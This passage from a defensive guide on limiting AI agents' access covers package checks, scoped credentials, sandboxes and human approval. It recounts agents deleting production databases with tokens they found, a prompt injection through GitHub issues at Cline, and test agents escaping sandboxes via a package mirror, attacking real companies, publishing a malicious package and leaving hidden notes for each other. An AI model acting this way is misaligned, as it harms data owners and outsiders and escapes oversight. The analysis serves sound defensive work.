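| No version has a known problem | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| 3.1 is vulnerable; 3.2 and 3.3 contain the fix | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| 3.1 and 3.2 are vulnerable; only 3.3 contains the fix | 3.3 | 3.3, if a person approves |
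| 3.3 is malicious, but nobody has noticed yet | 3.3 | 3.2 |

The agent can't tell the first situation from the last when it makes the choice, so the waiting period has to apply to every new release. Ordinary code can enforce it, because registries record when each version appeared. The code should also let a person approve an older version for compatibility, as in the Kotlin example.

An attacker who controls a package could try to bypass the waiting period by calling a malicious release an urgent security fix. The code should therefore look for the vulnerability in an independent database instead of trusting the release notes, and the person who approves an early installation should check that the fix is real. Even with these checks, waiting a week helps only if someone else finds the malicious code in that time.

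### Lockfiles, private registries and install scripts

A lockfile lets a company choose a project's packages once instead of at every installation. It records the exact version of every package, including indirect dependencies, usually with a hash of each file. If a registry later supplies a different file under the same version number, the hashes don't match and the installation fails. New releases also stay out of the project until someone updates the lockfile.

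If a malicious release is already in the lockfile, every later installation will fetch it again while it remains available. The maintenance agent should therefore install packages strictly from the lockfile during routine work, and any change to the lockfile should have to pass the name, source and version checks. Build steps in GitHub Actions should also be pinned, because their owners can move a label such as "version 4" to different code. YUL corrects such a label by replacing it with a hash that identifies one exact state of the code.

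A private registry can enforce these checks for the whole company. The company runs its own server, copies in only the packages that meet its rules, and sets its package managers to use no other source. If an agent asks for an invented package name or yesterday's release, the installation fails. This also blocks the untrusted registries that most agents accepted in Bagmar and Saraf's tests, provided the agent can't change the installer's settings or reach other registries directly. But the server provides little protection if it automatically copies everything from PyPI. Someone also has to handle requests for new packages, and developers may look for ways around the server if the answers take too long.

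Companies can also turn off install scripts. npm has a setting for this, and Python developers can often choose packages that need no setup script. Some packages won't work without their scripts, so companies have to allow those individually.

Turning off install scripts doesn't stop code that runs when a program imports the package. In Bagmar and Saraf's Python experiments, the test package from the untrusted registry contained such code, and their request to check that the main module loaded was enough to run that code. The maintenance agent should therefore install and test a new package on a machine that has neither the database password nor the administrator key.

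## Giving agents access to cloud accounts and build pipelines

The maintenance agent can test a new package without any real keys, but it needs one to deploy the next version of the booking application. Many agents already have this kind of access. *Supabase rebuilds its backend for agent-native governance* (Knight, 2026) reports that agents create 60 percent of the new databases at Supabase, a database hosting company. The figure covers one provider and doesn't show how many of those databases hold real customers' data. Where they do, the safety of that data depends on what the agent's key allows, because a cloud platform will promptly delete a database when an agent with permission requests it.

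### How a cloud service decides whether to obey

A program controls a cloud platform by sending requests to its API. Each request names an action and includes a credential. The platform then checks whose credential it is, the action, the resource it would affect, and conditions such as the network address the request came from. advancedweb.hu's *IAM policy evaluation logic explained with examples* describes these as filters, so a rule applies only to requests that match all of them.

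On Amazon Web Services (AWS), administrators write such rules in policies. If no rule allows a request, AWS refuses it. Suppose one rule lets the maintenance agent do anything with a set of stored files, and another forbids it to delete them. According to AWS's *Policy evaluation logic*, an explicit denial overrides any permission, so the agent can read and change the files but can't delete them. A company can also set limits for all its accounts. AWS explains that a request must then be allowed by both the company-wide limits and the user's own policy.

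None of these checks can determine the caller's reason for an action. If the maintenance agent sends a call to delete a disk, the platform checks whether the credential allows it. The same call could come from a developer, a thief who copied the credential, or an agent that misunderstood its task. Many API credentials are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has them. If a token allows more than the agent's task requires, the platform treats the extra actions as authorized too.

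Agents often act under a person's identity, which makes their calls harder to restrict. AWS runs a server that gives agents access through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. According to AWS, this server uses the user's own credentials, so the agent can do whatever the user can unless a rule forbids it. AWS marks calls that go through the server and shows how a policy can use the mark to let agents read stored files but not delete them. Google Cloud's *Prevent read-write MCP tool use* recommends similar rules to protect live resources.

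Some of an agent's calls can lack the mark. According to AWS, companies that run their own MCP server have to label the agent's calls themselves. An agent with a shell could also bypass the server and call the platform directly with the user's key, and that call would look like the user's own. If the agent has a separate identity, every call made with its key is attributed to the agent, whether or not the call goes through the server.

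### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday, 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a car rental software company. About 30 hours later, the company's founder described what happened (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, replied (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). Both had a stake, since Crane had contacted lawyers and Railway was defending its product, but their accounts agree on the main sequence of events.

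The agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in Cursor, was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system where developers test changes before customers see them. A credential didn't match, and the agent tried to fix this by deleting a volume (a virtual disk). It searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in his Railway account. The agent sent one delete call, and Railway immediately deleted the production volume.

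Crane says that both Cursor's built-in rules and his own project's rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. When he asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging. This explanation, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because a model can write a plausible explanation whether or not it is accurate.

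Crane and Abdelwahab differ on how narrowly Railway tokens could be restricted. Crane wrote that every token had full permissions and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one workspace, or to one project and even one environment within it. He concedes that Railway's process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious.

They also disagree about the backups. Crane said Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, so the call destroyed both and left him with a three-month-old copy. Abdelwahab says Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* confirms that Railway later recovered the database, so Crane's first account overstated the permanent loss.

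The interruption still harmed rental firms, which had customers at the counter on Saturday morning and no record of reservations made in the previous three months. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Railway already had a safeguard that could have prevented most of this. When someone deleted a volume through its website, Railway waited 48 hours before carrying out the deletion, and the person could cancel it during that time. The API had no such delay. Railway has since added one and also delays the deletion of backups.

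### A similar report about Claude Opus 5

*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes a comparable loss that a developer reported in late July 2026. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live Supabase database of a personal project and let it run commands and fix problems. The agent used Prisma, a database tool, to compare two versions of the database's structure. This comparison needs a "shadow database", a scratch copy that Prisma empties at the start of each run. The agent gave Prisma the live database's address for the shadow database, and Prisma wiped all 22 tables.

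The evidence for this case is weaker than for PocketOS. Antipov relies on the developer's Reddit post. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676*, which dates the event to 28 July, lists that post and two later write-ups and uses the word "reportedly". Prisma's account (Madden, 2026, in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*) describes a wipe in late July with the same cause but doesn't name the model. It confirms that Prisma empties the shadow database without user approval, which makes the report plausible but doesn't independently verify it. The developer said the project wasn't critical and most of the content was recoverable.

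If the report is accurate, the developer had given this agent access to the live database, so it didn't go looking for a key. The command is also harder to recognize as dangerous than the one at PocketOS because it is a planning command, and a person or filter watching for words such as "delete" could easily have let it through. A read-only database login would have made the wipe fail, whatever the command was called.

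Other reports suggest the problem isn't limited to one company's models. *Critical Bug Report*, an unverified post on Google's developer forum, says a Supabase database was wiped after a session with Google's Antigravity and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The user had asked for help with an administrator login.

Shared infrastructure can make one wrong command much more destructive. The Tom's Hardware article *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* describes how Alexey Grigorev put two websites under one setup in Terraform, a tool that creates and destroys cloud resources according to a written description. Claude had advised keeping the sites separate, but Grigorev thought this wasn't worth the cost and trouble. While cleaning up duplicate resources for him, the agent ran Terraform's destroy command, which removed both sites, a database with two and a half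 years of records, and the snapshots he had counted on as backups. AWS support helped him restore the data within about a day.

### The Cline compromise

None of these deletions involved an outsider. At Cline, which makes an open-source coding agent, an outsider published software under the company's name. The outsider probably got in through a build pipeline, a series of automated jobs that test, package and publish software.

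On 21 December 2025, Cline added a job to its GitHub pipeline in which Claude read and answered each new issue (a bug report or request). Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and Claude could run shell commands. Cline's own *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) concludes that this was equivalent to giving every GitHub user a shell.

As Willison notes, the job that read issues didn't have the secrets needed to publish new versions, which limited the damage a prompt injection could do directly. But GitHub lets jobs save downloaded files in a cache to avoid fetching them again, and this job shared a cache with the one that published a test version of Cline every night. An intruder who could run code in the issue-reading job could replace files in the cache. The nightly job would then load those files and run the intruder's code with access to the publishing credentials. An ordering session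 that reads notes from a research session has the same weakness.

The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026. He got no useful answer and published it on 9 February in *Clinejection*, under the name adnanthekhan. Cline removed the job within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one working. A management page showed no active tokens, so Cline didn't notice the mistake. On 10 February, an anonymous person told Khan that they had working Cline credentials. Khan told Cline, which replied the next day that all the old tokens were invalid.

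On 17 February, someone used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. It added one instruction, which installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program. Likhith (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads in the eight hours before Cline withdrew the version. Cline's advisory, *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (OSV, 2026), rates the severity as low because OpenClaw isn't malicious, but the same install script could have run malicious code.

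The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others, so it may not support describing them as one continuous attack from a public issue to a released package.

| Step | How certain it is |
|---|---|
| Text in an issue could make the agent run a stranger's code | Established: Khan did this repeatedly in a copy of the project |
| Such code could reach the publishing credentials through the cache | Cline accepts this; Khan describes testing only the first step |
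| Someone altered Cline's cache before 9 February | Likely: nightly jobs failed in an unusual way between 31 January and 3 February |
| Someone published version 2.3.0 with an exposed token | Established: Cline confirms it |
| That person got the token by way of a public issue | Inferred: Khan calls this the most obvious path but says it is unclear |

Cline's advisory doesn't explain how the intruder got the token, and The Hacker News (2026) says it is unclear who was responsible. The AI Incident Database's record, *Incident 1680*, also says the intruder "reportedly" got in through the issue.

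### Which controls would have broken each chain

The next table shows how each control would have affected the three main cases. For Cline, it assumes that the inferred route is correct.

| Control | PocketOS | Claude Opus 5 report | Cline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate identity for the agent | Only if it could find no other token | Yes, with read-only access to live data | The job had its own limited permissions, but the shared cache bypassed them |
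| Token limited to one environment | Yes, if limited to staging | Yes, if limited to a test database | Probably, if the nightly token could publish only test versions |
| Short expiry | Only if the token had expired by that Friday | No | Probably |
| Broker that holds the secret | Yes, if it refused deletions | Yes, if it refused access to live data | Probably, if the nightly job never held the token |
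| No publishing rights where public text is read | Not relevant | Not relevant | Yes, if the rule also covered the cache |
| Delayed deletion | Yes, because Crane could have cancelled it | No | Not relevant |
| Backups under another account | Faster recovery | Fuller recovery | Not relevant |

Limiting Crane's token to one environment might not have been enough. He needed it to manage domains, and if those belonged to the live service, the token would have had to work in production. Abdelwahab's list includes no ordinary token that can change domains but not delete volumes, though it does mention finer permissions for outside apps that a user signs in to. Abdelwahab says the right scope existed, but Crane reasonably argues that tokens should also be limited by operation.

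A token can also have broader access than its name implies. Khan found that Cline's credentials for nightly releases could also publish production releases, because two of the marketplaces tied tokens to the publisher and Cline used the same npm package for both kinds of release. He recommends publishing test versions under a different name with a different account.

Delayed deletion covers only the operations for which the platform offers it. Railway's delay applies to deleting a whole volume. In the Opus 5 case, Prisma emptied the tables but left the database in place, so a delay on deleting databases would have made no difference. A delay can also be too short. If an agent deletes a rarely used disk on Friday afternoon, a 48-hour delay ends on Sunday afternoon, before anyone returns to work. A week would be safer for resources that nobody checks daily, though the company would pay for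 the extra storage.

A company can keep backups out of the agent's reach by running a program in a second account that copies the live database every night. The live account holds no credential for the second one. The program should keep copies from several dates, because otherwise it might replace the last good copy with a copy of damaged data.

### Short-lived credentials and brokers

A long-lived token is dangerous mainly because people forget about it. The intruder at Cline used the npm token eight days after Khan's disclosure. A token that expired at the end of each nightly job would have been useless by then, although an intruder running code inside the job could still have published something immediately.

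Package registries offer trusted publishing, in which GitHub confirms the build job's identity and the registry accepts the release without a stored token. Plate (2026) says Cline had already set this up, but the intruder bypassed it with what was apparently a long-lived token. Plate advises maintainers to disable long-lived tokens when they enable trusted publishing. Cline has now done so, and it also tests whether revoked credentials have stopped working instead of relying on a management page.

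A credential broker is a program that keeps the real secrets and issues an agent a temporary, limited credential for each task. Hartman's *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy* proposes a design with two parts. One part approves or rejects requests but can't read any secrets. The other holds the secrets but acts only on approvals that the first has signed.

In Hartman's example, an agent that monitors cloud systems needs to read performance data, query a database, open a support ticket and send a message. It would normally hold four permanent credentials. With the broker, it identifies itself, asks to read the performance data and gets a token that allows only that and lasts 60 seconds. It has to ask again to query the database. If someone hijacks the agent after the first step, they get only a minute of read access. Low-risk requests go through automatically, while riskier ones wait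 for a person.

Hartman gives no test results for this proposal. The short token lifetime would do little against an agent that makes its own mistakes. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, well within the lifetime of a 60-second token. The broker would have helped there only by refusing to issue a token for deleting production data, so someone has to write rules for it about which tasks justify which actions. The part that holds the secrets is also an attractive target, and an intruder who controlled it completely could probably skip the approval check.

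Hartman's design also plants fake credentials where a hijacked agent might look. If anyone tries one, the broker cancels all the agent's access and alerts staff. At PocketOS, a decoy would have helped only if the agent had found it before the real token, so deleting old tokens is more reliable.

Railway's own MCP server works a little like a broker. The user signs in through a browser and selects the projects the agent may use, and the agent gets short-lived tokens with nothing stored on disk. The server's fixed list of tools prevents the agent from calling other operations through that server, but the agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong service, or bypass the server if someone has left an old token in a file. Abdelwahab's claim that the list makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is therefore too strong.

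### One policy, broad and then narrow

The invented company's maintenance agent currently runs on a machine that holds a developer's administrator key. A single rule lets the agent use that key to take any action on anything in the company's cloud account, at any time and from anywhere. The team chose this setup so that nothing the agent tried would fail.

To narrow the agent's access, the developer first moves the live application, the test environment and the backups into three separate accounts. The developer then gives the agent its own identity and removes the administrator key from the machine. The new rules fit in a table.

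| Who | Action | Resource | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance agent | Create, change and delete | Everything in the test account | Token lasts 15 minutes |
| Maintenance agent | Read | The live application's error log | Token lasts 15 minutes |
| Maintenance agent | Request a release | The live application | Automated tests have passed |
| Everyone | Delete: forbidden | The live database and all backups | Two named administrators can lift the ban together |

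The agent only submits a new version. A separate program with its own credential runs the tests and puts the version online. The ban on deletion applies to the whole company, so it would also block deletions made with a stray copy of the administrator key, as long as that key can't edit the ban.

Some providers now directly support the pattern behind the error log rule. *Operate with confidence* (Eubank, Fletcher and colleagues, 2026) describes a Supabase tool that lets a coding agent run read-only queries on a live project's logs. Reading logs still carries risk, because strangers can trigger entries and some entries may include client data.

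Suppose the agent sends a delete call to the wrong place, as happened at PocketOS. The last row of the table covers a less direct mistake, in which the agent writes a faulty new version that deletes bookings when it runs.

| What the mistake is aimed at | Under the broad policy | Under the narrow policy |
|---|---|---|
| Test database | Deleted | Deleted, but staff can rebuild it from made-up data |
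| Live database | Deleted | Refused |
| Backups | Deleted | Refused |
| Live servers | Deleted | Refused |
| Error log | Deleted | Refused |
| Domain settings | Deleted, so clients can't find the application | Refused |
| Clients' bookings, through a faulty release | Deleted, possibly with no backup left | Deleted if the tests miss the fault, but staff can restore the last nightly copy |

### What a narrow policy costs

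The narrow policy will block some legitimate work. Suppose clients ask to see which meeting rooms have wheelchair access. The maintenance agent can write and test the code, but the live database needs a new column, and the agent isn't allowed to change the database's structure. A developer has to make the change, so the 300 client firms will have to wait if the developer is on holiday.

If the agent has permission to add columns to the live database, it can often remove them too. A narrower solution is to have another program change the database's structure. Madden describes a planned Prisma service that would test a change on a copy of the live database and back up the database immediately before applying it. The agent could request the change without having the database password. Prisma sells the databases the service would work with, and it hadn't released the service when Madden wrote.

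Permissions also tend to accumulate again after being cut back. Each time an agent is refused access, its team adds a permission, usually for a good reason, and the team rarely removes any. The company can slow this down by giving each added permission an end date, so that it expires unless someone decides to renew it. It can also check the platform's records every few months and remove any permissions the agent hasn't used.

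An agent that is denied access can respond by looking for other credentials. The PocketOS agent went looking for a token after it ran into a credential problem, and an agent in Anthropic's internal log did much the same when a service refused its login. Narrowing an agent's permissions while leaving other keys within reach may therefore lead it to use those keys more often. The company should clear old keys from the machine before it tightens the policy, and tell the agent whom to ask when a call fails.

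The agent can do harm even when the policy works as intended. It can rent a hundred servers in the test account, so that account needs a spending cap. If someone fills the test database with real client records to make testing more realistic, the agent can leak or delete them, because the policy doesn't protect anything in the test account.

The permission to request a release is the most powerful one left. A new version of the application runs with the application's own database password, so an agent that can get code past the tests can do almost anything the application can. The company can reduce this risk by giving the application a database login that can change bookings but can't delete whole tables, though that login could still delete 300 firms' bookings one at a time. Releasing each new version to a few clients first would give staff a chance to notice missing bookings before the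 other clients lose theirs.

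## Limiting what an agent can reach over the network

The narrow policy controls only what the maintenance agent can do inside the company's cloud account. The agent could still use the internet to send out client data it found in the error log or, as happened several times in 2026, to break into a stranger's systems. To prevent that, the company has to limit which outside computers the agent can contact.

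### What a sandbox isolates

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses an agent can reach. The file limit gives the agent a copy of the project and hides the rest of the disk, including any keys stored there. The process limit stops the agent's commands from reading or interfering with other programs on the machine. The network limit determines which outbound connections the agent can make.

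Many sandboxes are containers, which share the host machine's operating system kernel, so a flaw in the kernel can let a program escape. A virtual machine runs its own kernel, and a program that takes over that kernel must still break out of the virtual machine to reach the host. In either case, the harness can run outside the sandbox and pass text between it and the model, so the agent can work even if its commands have no network access.

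An allowlist names the addresses an agent may connect to, and a gateway outside the sandbox blocks connections to any others. If the list were enforced inside the sandbox, an agent with a shell might be able to edit it. The gateway applies a fixed rule, so text in a web page can't change which connections it allows. But a gateway that doesn't decrypt web traffic can usually detect only which site the agent is contacting, not whether the agent is downloading a manual or uploading client data.

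### How permitted connections carry data out

A package mirror is a private registry that supplies copies of public packages. Many mirrors fetch missing packages from the public registry on request, which sends the requested name out to the internet. Such a mirror also has the internet connection that the sandbox lacks, so a flaw in its software can let an agent use it as a relay to the internet. Agents that can also write to the mirror can use it to leave each other messages.

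Name lookups can also leak data, and they are easy to overlook. Before connecting to a website, a computer requests the site's numeric address from a name server, which may pass the request to a server run by the site's owner. The requested name can contain a little data, which gets out even if the gateway then blocks the connection. The gateway can prevent this by looking up names itself, and only those on the list of allowed sites.

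Permitted web services are the widest route, because many of them accept material from anyone. If the allowlist includes a code-hosting site, the agent can reach strangers' projects there as well as the company's own. Allowing only downloads gives limited protection, because the address of a requested page can also contain data, as in Willison's example of loading an image. Before allowing a site, the company therefore needs to check both whether it trusts the site's owner and what the site lets other users do.

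### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI described the incident in an August technical report. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI wanted them to work on the software in the test, but many looked for the answers elsewhere and guessed that Hugging Face might have them.

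The sandboxes had no direct internet connection. Agents could install packages through an internal mirror, and some other workloads could read web pages through a centrally controlled cache. OpenAI expected this setup to keep the agents off the public internet, but the mirror's software had previously unknown flaws.

The first warning had come in mid-May, when agents began leaving notes for each other on the mirror. They could do this without hacking it because OpenAI had given them a shared credential for installing packages. In late June they took control of the mirror, and their heavy use made it unavailable on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, removed the shared credential and blocked the flaws it knew about. The security tests resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents used a different flaw to reach the internet through the mirror again.

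The agents then found credentials that users of Hugging Face and other services had accidentally made public. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets in Hugging Face's live system, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator access to a server cluster. They also stored material in a stranger's account at another company and broke into an application that a customer ran on Modal, a cloud service. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI linked its agents to it.

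In response, OpenAI cut off outbound traffic from these sandboxes and removed the mirror from them. Its new design runs risky workloads in virtual machines, with one network barrier at the sandbox and an independent one around the whole cluster. These workloads can reach the internet only through a cached service, if at all, and technical controls are supposed to stop them from changing their own barriers. OpenAI said many workloads involving its Astra models would stay paused until it had moved them to the stricter setup.

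Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, analysed the agents' behaviour. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, so the account of the earlier warnings comes largely from OpenAI's own investigation.

### Three organizations and a malicious package

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that Claude models gained access to the live systems of three organizations in 6 of 141,006 test runs. The models were playing capture the flag, an exercise in which the player breaks into a machine to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access. Anthropic also believed there was no access, but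 a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that provided the test environment, had left the connection open, so the models could reach the internet without bypassing any barrier.

In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It obtained credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the company was real.

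In the sixth run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, using the name of an unregistered package it had found in the exercise's setup instructions. The package was public for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's malware scanner, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's systems. Waiting a week before installing new releases would have kept the package off an ordinary developer's machine, but a malware scanner has to install new packages to do its job.

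Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) corrects this account and adds a fourth incident, from January, that the first search had missed. In July, Anthropic had attributed the attacks mainly to the models' belief that they were in a simulation. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

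*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes Anthropic's changes to security for model evaluations. Partners who test models with reduced safeguards against cyberattacks should by default allow only one outside connection, to the model itself, and keep the keys for it outside the sandbox. They should also check the isolation before every evaluation. Instructions should tell the model not to use the internet rather than claim that it has no access, because if that claim is false, the model may mistake real systems for part of the exercise. Anthropic has also added a classifier that monitors Anthropic's own tests live and blocks attempts to escape or to use unexpected internet access. Anthropic says that the company-wide security effort it began in April overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

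### An open connection at the UK AI Security Institute

The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, covers 122 runs with seven models, in which agents had to solve a security challenge in a simulated network. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems, but AISI gave them internet access so that they could download tools. It also switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure what the models could do.

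In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and created several fake identities to press a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. The agent also sent messages and files to real people, and one agent left public notes that later agents found and used. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

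None of the agents tried to break out of the sandbox. The isolation of files and processes worked as AISI had designed it to, and every harmful attempt went out through the connection AISI had allowed. Faulty instructions may partly explain these attempts, because in some runs they led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But agents also made such attempts in some runs where they had everything they needed.

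AISI noticed the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when general security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers. It stopped all the runs within an hour. Since then it has been adding finer network controls and live monitoring to these tests, and staff must now justify granting internet access, which was previously the default. In an October follow-up, AISI (2026) argued that the environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

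### What these cases show about everyday agents

We can't estimate a rate for purchasing or coding agents from the incidents, because rates varied widely between the tests. AISI found unsanctioned actions in about 8 percent of its runs, and Anthropic's first search found break-ins in about 0.004 percent. AISI had deliberately connected its agents to the internet, while Anthropic counted every run in which Claude might have obtained a connection. The models and tasks also differed. METR (2026), which runs its own evaluations of AI models, reported that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

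These agents had instructions to attack targets in an exercise, and they ran without some of the safeguards that customers get. OpenAI later repeated ExploitGym with the harness and instructions from its commercial coding product. In these preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to compromise systems outside the task could fall by a factor of more than 100. Anthropic says that the cyberattack filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents. Both companies were testing their own products after the fact. A filter for cyberattacks would also be unlikely to detect an agent pasting client data into a public bug report.

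Some of the behaviour may be specific to one model. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that when Anthropic replayed the AISI run from a particular point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of attempts, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models. Because the replays started partway through, they don't show how often each model would have reached that point. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found the problems especially prominent in Mythos 5 but found similar results in models from other companies. Mythos 5 often attacked in simulated situations even though, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people.

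The evidence closest to everyday work comes from OpenAI's training runs, some of which had nothing to do with security. On 8 May, an agent was asked to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive. The task was effectively impossible because the sandbox blocked the internet. The agent kept looking for a way to do it, and tried but failed to break into the package mirror to get online. The model was still in training, but an office worker might make the same request.

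Blocked or impossible tasks also mattered in the July attack. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the mirror came from those 198. The maintenance agent will run into smaller obstacles whenever a download fails or a page is off limits. A tight network limit creates more of these obstacles, so the agent needs an easy way to report that it can't finish.

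After the OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler concluded in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that two cases didn't establish an industry pattern but showed that the risk was no longer hypothetical. AISI's report adds a third case, but it isn't entirely independent because it involved the same kind of test and two of the same models.

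### Four settings for the maintenance agent

The company that runs the booking application can choose among four network settings for the maintenance agent's sandbox. Each setting in the table permits the work allowed by the settings above it and carries their risks.

| Setting | Work it permits | Loss that remains |
|---|---|---|
| No network | Fixing bugs and running tests with packages already in the sandbox | A spoiled working copy; harmful code or client data in the finished change |
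| Package mirror only | Installing and updating approved packages | A malicious package that the mirror accepted; an escape through a flaw in the mirror |
| Short allowlist | Reading chosen documentation, using the test account, requesting a release | Data sent to a listed site; instructions planted on a listed page; misuse of the test account |
| Open access | Any research, any online service | Anything the agent can read, sent anywhere; attacks on strangers |

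Under the first setting, the harness can still copy the code and a bug report into the sandbox, let the agent work, and copy the finished change out for testing and release. But the agent can't update packages this way, which is a large part of its job.

A package mirror is therefore a reasonable setting for routine work, if the company restricts it more tightly than OpenAI restricted its own. The agent should have its own read-only credential. The mirror should have no internet connection, and a separate program should copy in approved packages. An agent that took over such a mirror still couldn't get online through it, but it could replace packages that other people install. OpenAI's agents did replace a stored file in the mirror with one of their own, although OpenAI found no sign that anything else ran it. Hashes in a lockfile would catch a replaced package, provided the lockfile is stored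 where the agent can't make unchecked changes to it.

The agent could get around the short allowlist through the test account. Under the narrow policy, it may create anything there, including a server with an open internet connection, and from that server it could do whatever the gateway had blocked. Unless the company applies the same network limits to the test account, the allowlist will do little more than add a step for the agent. OpenAI now blocks the creation of internet-facing entry points in its research cloud, after agents there created some.

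Unrestricted network access is hard to justify for an agent that handles client data, even with a person watching, because data can leak in seconds. If fixing a bug requires searching widely online, the company can start a second agent in a sandbox that has open network access but no client data, code or credentials, and have a developer pass its findings to the first agent.

The purchasing agent needs the open web more, since a short list of sites would exclude every supplier the company doesn't already know. Keeping credentials and private files out of its research session protects the company, but the AISI case shows that an agent without them can still harm outsiders by opening accounts and sending messages. A service that fetches pages for the agent, but refuses to log in or submit forms, would permit most price comparisons and prevent much of this harm. The company would have to test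 that the service blocks these actions, because in May OpenAI's agents used its controlled web cache to create repositories on Hugging Face with other people's credentials.

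## How much human approval catches

Several of these controls still depend on a person. A developer has to approve a security fix that is less than a week old, and a purchase that falls outside its mandate goes back to the office manager. These approvals are worth the delay only if the person refuses bad requests and allows good ones. In experiments from 2026, people refused between about one in seven and about three in four bad requests, depending on what they saw and how much else they had to approve.

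### Anthropic's comparison of people and software

Anthropic published the largest test in August 2026, when it announced that an automated reviewer would become the default in Claude Code. A research vendor supplied 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, and they worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The swap changed only the displayed text, so approving it did no harm.

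The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6 percent), while the automated reviewer blocked 937 of them (89 percent). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the rest of this table can be calculated from that.

| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

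If a command had needed approval from both the automated reviewer and these testers, 943 would have been blocked, only six more than with the automated reviewer alone. The catch rate would have risen from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

Testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's refusal rate stayed flat. The drop looks like fatigue, though part of it may have arisen because testers who clicked quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts.

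Anthropic was testing its own product, and parts of the design favoured the software. The danger was visible in the text of the commands, which suits a model that reads text. A person has the advantage when the danger depends on something only they know, such as which of two similarly named jobs is theirs. The testers also had no data to lose. And the announcement doesn't give the number of harmless commands the automated reviewer blocked, although a program that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. For these reasons, 13.6 percent is a poor estimate of how well developers protect their own live database. Still, these problems seem unlikely to explain a gap of 75 percentage points.

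Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, looking for harm the user hadn't explicitly requested. Serious harm, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automated reviewer. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who chose automation may do different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

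### What a 97 percent approval rate can't show

Users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of its permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click without reading. That may well be true, but the approval rate alone doesn't prove it, because most of the commands are probably safe.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, five of which are dangerous. A perfect reviewer refuses those five and approves 99.5 percent. A careless reviewer who refuses 30 at random approves only 97 percent, but on average lets through nearly all of the dangerous requests. Measuring attention requires knowing which requests a person should have refused, and the swapped prompt in Anthropic's experiment provided that.

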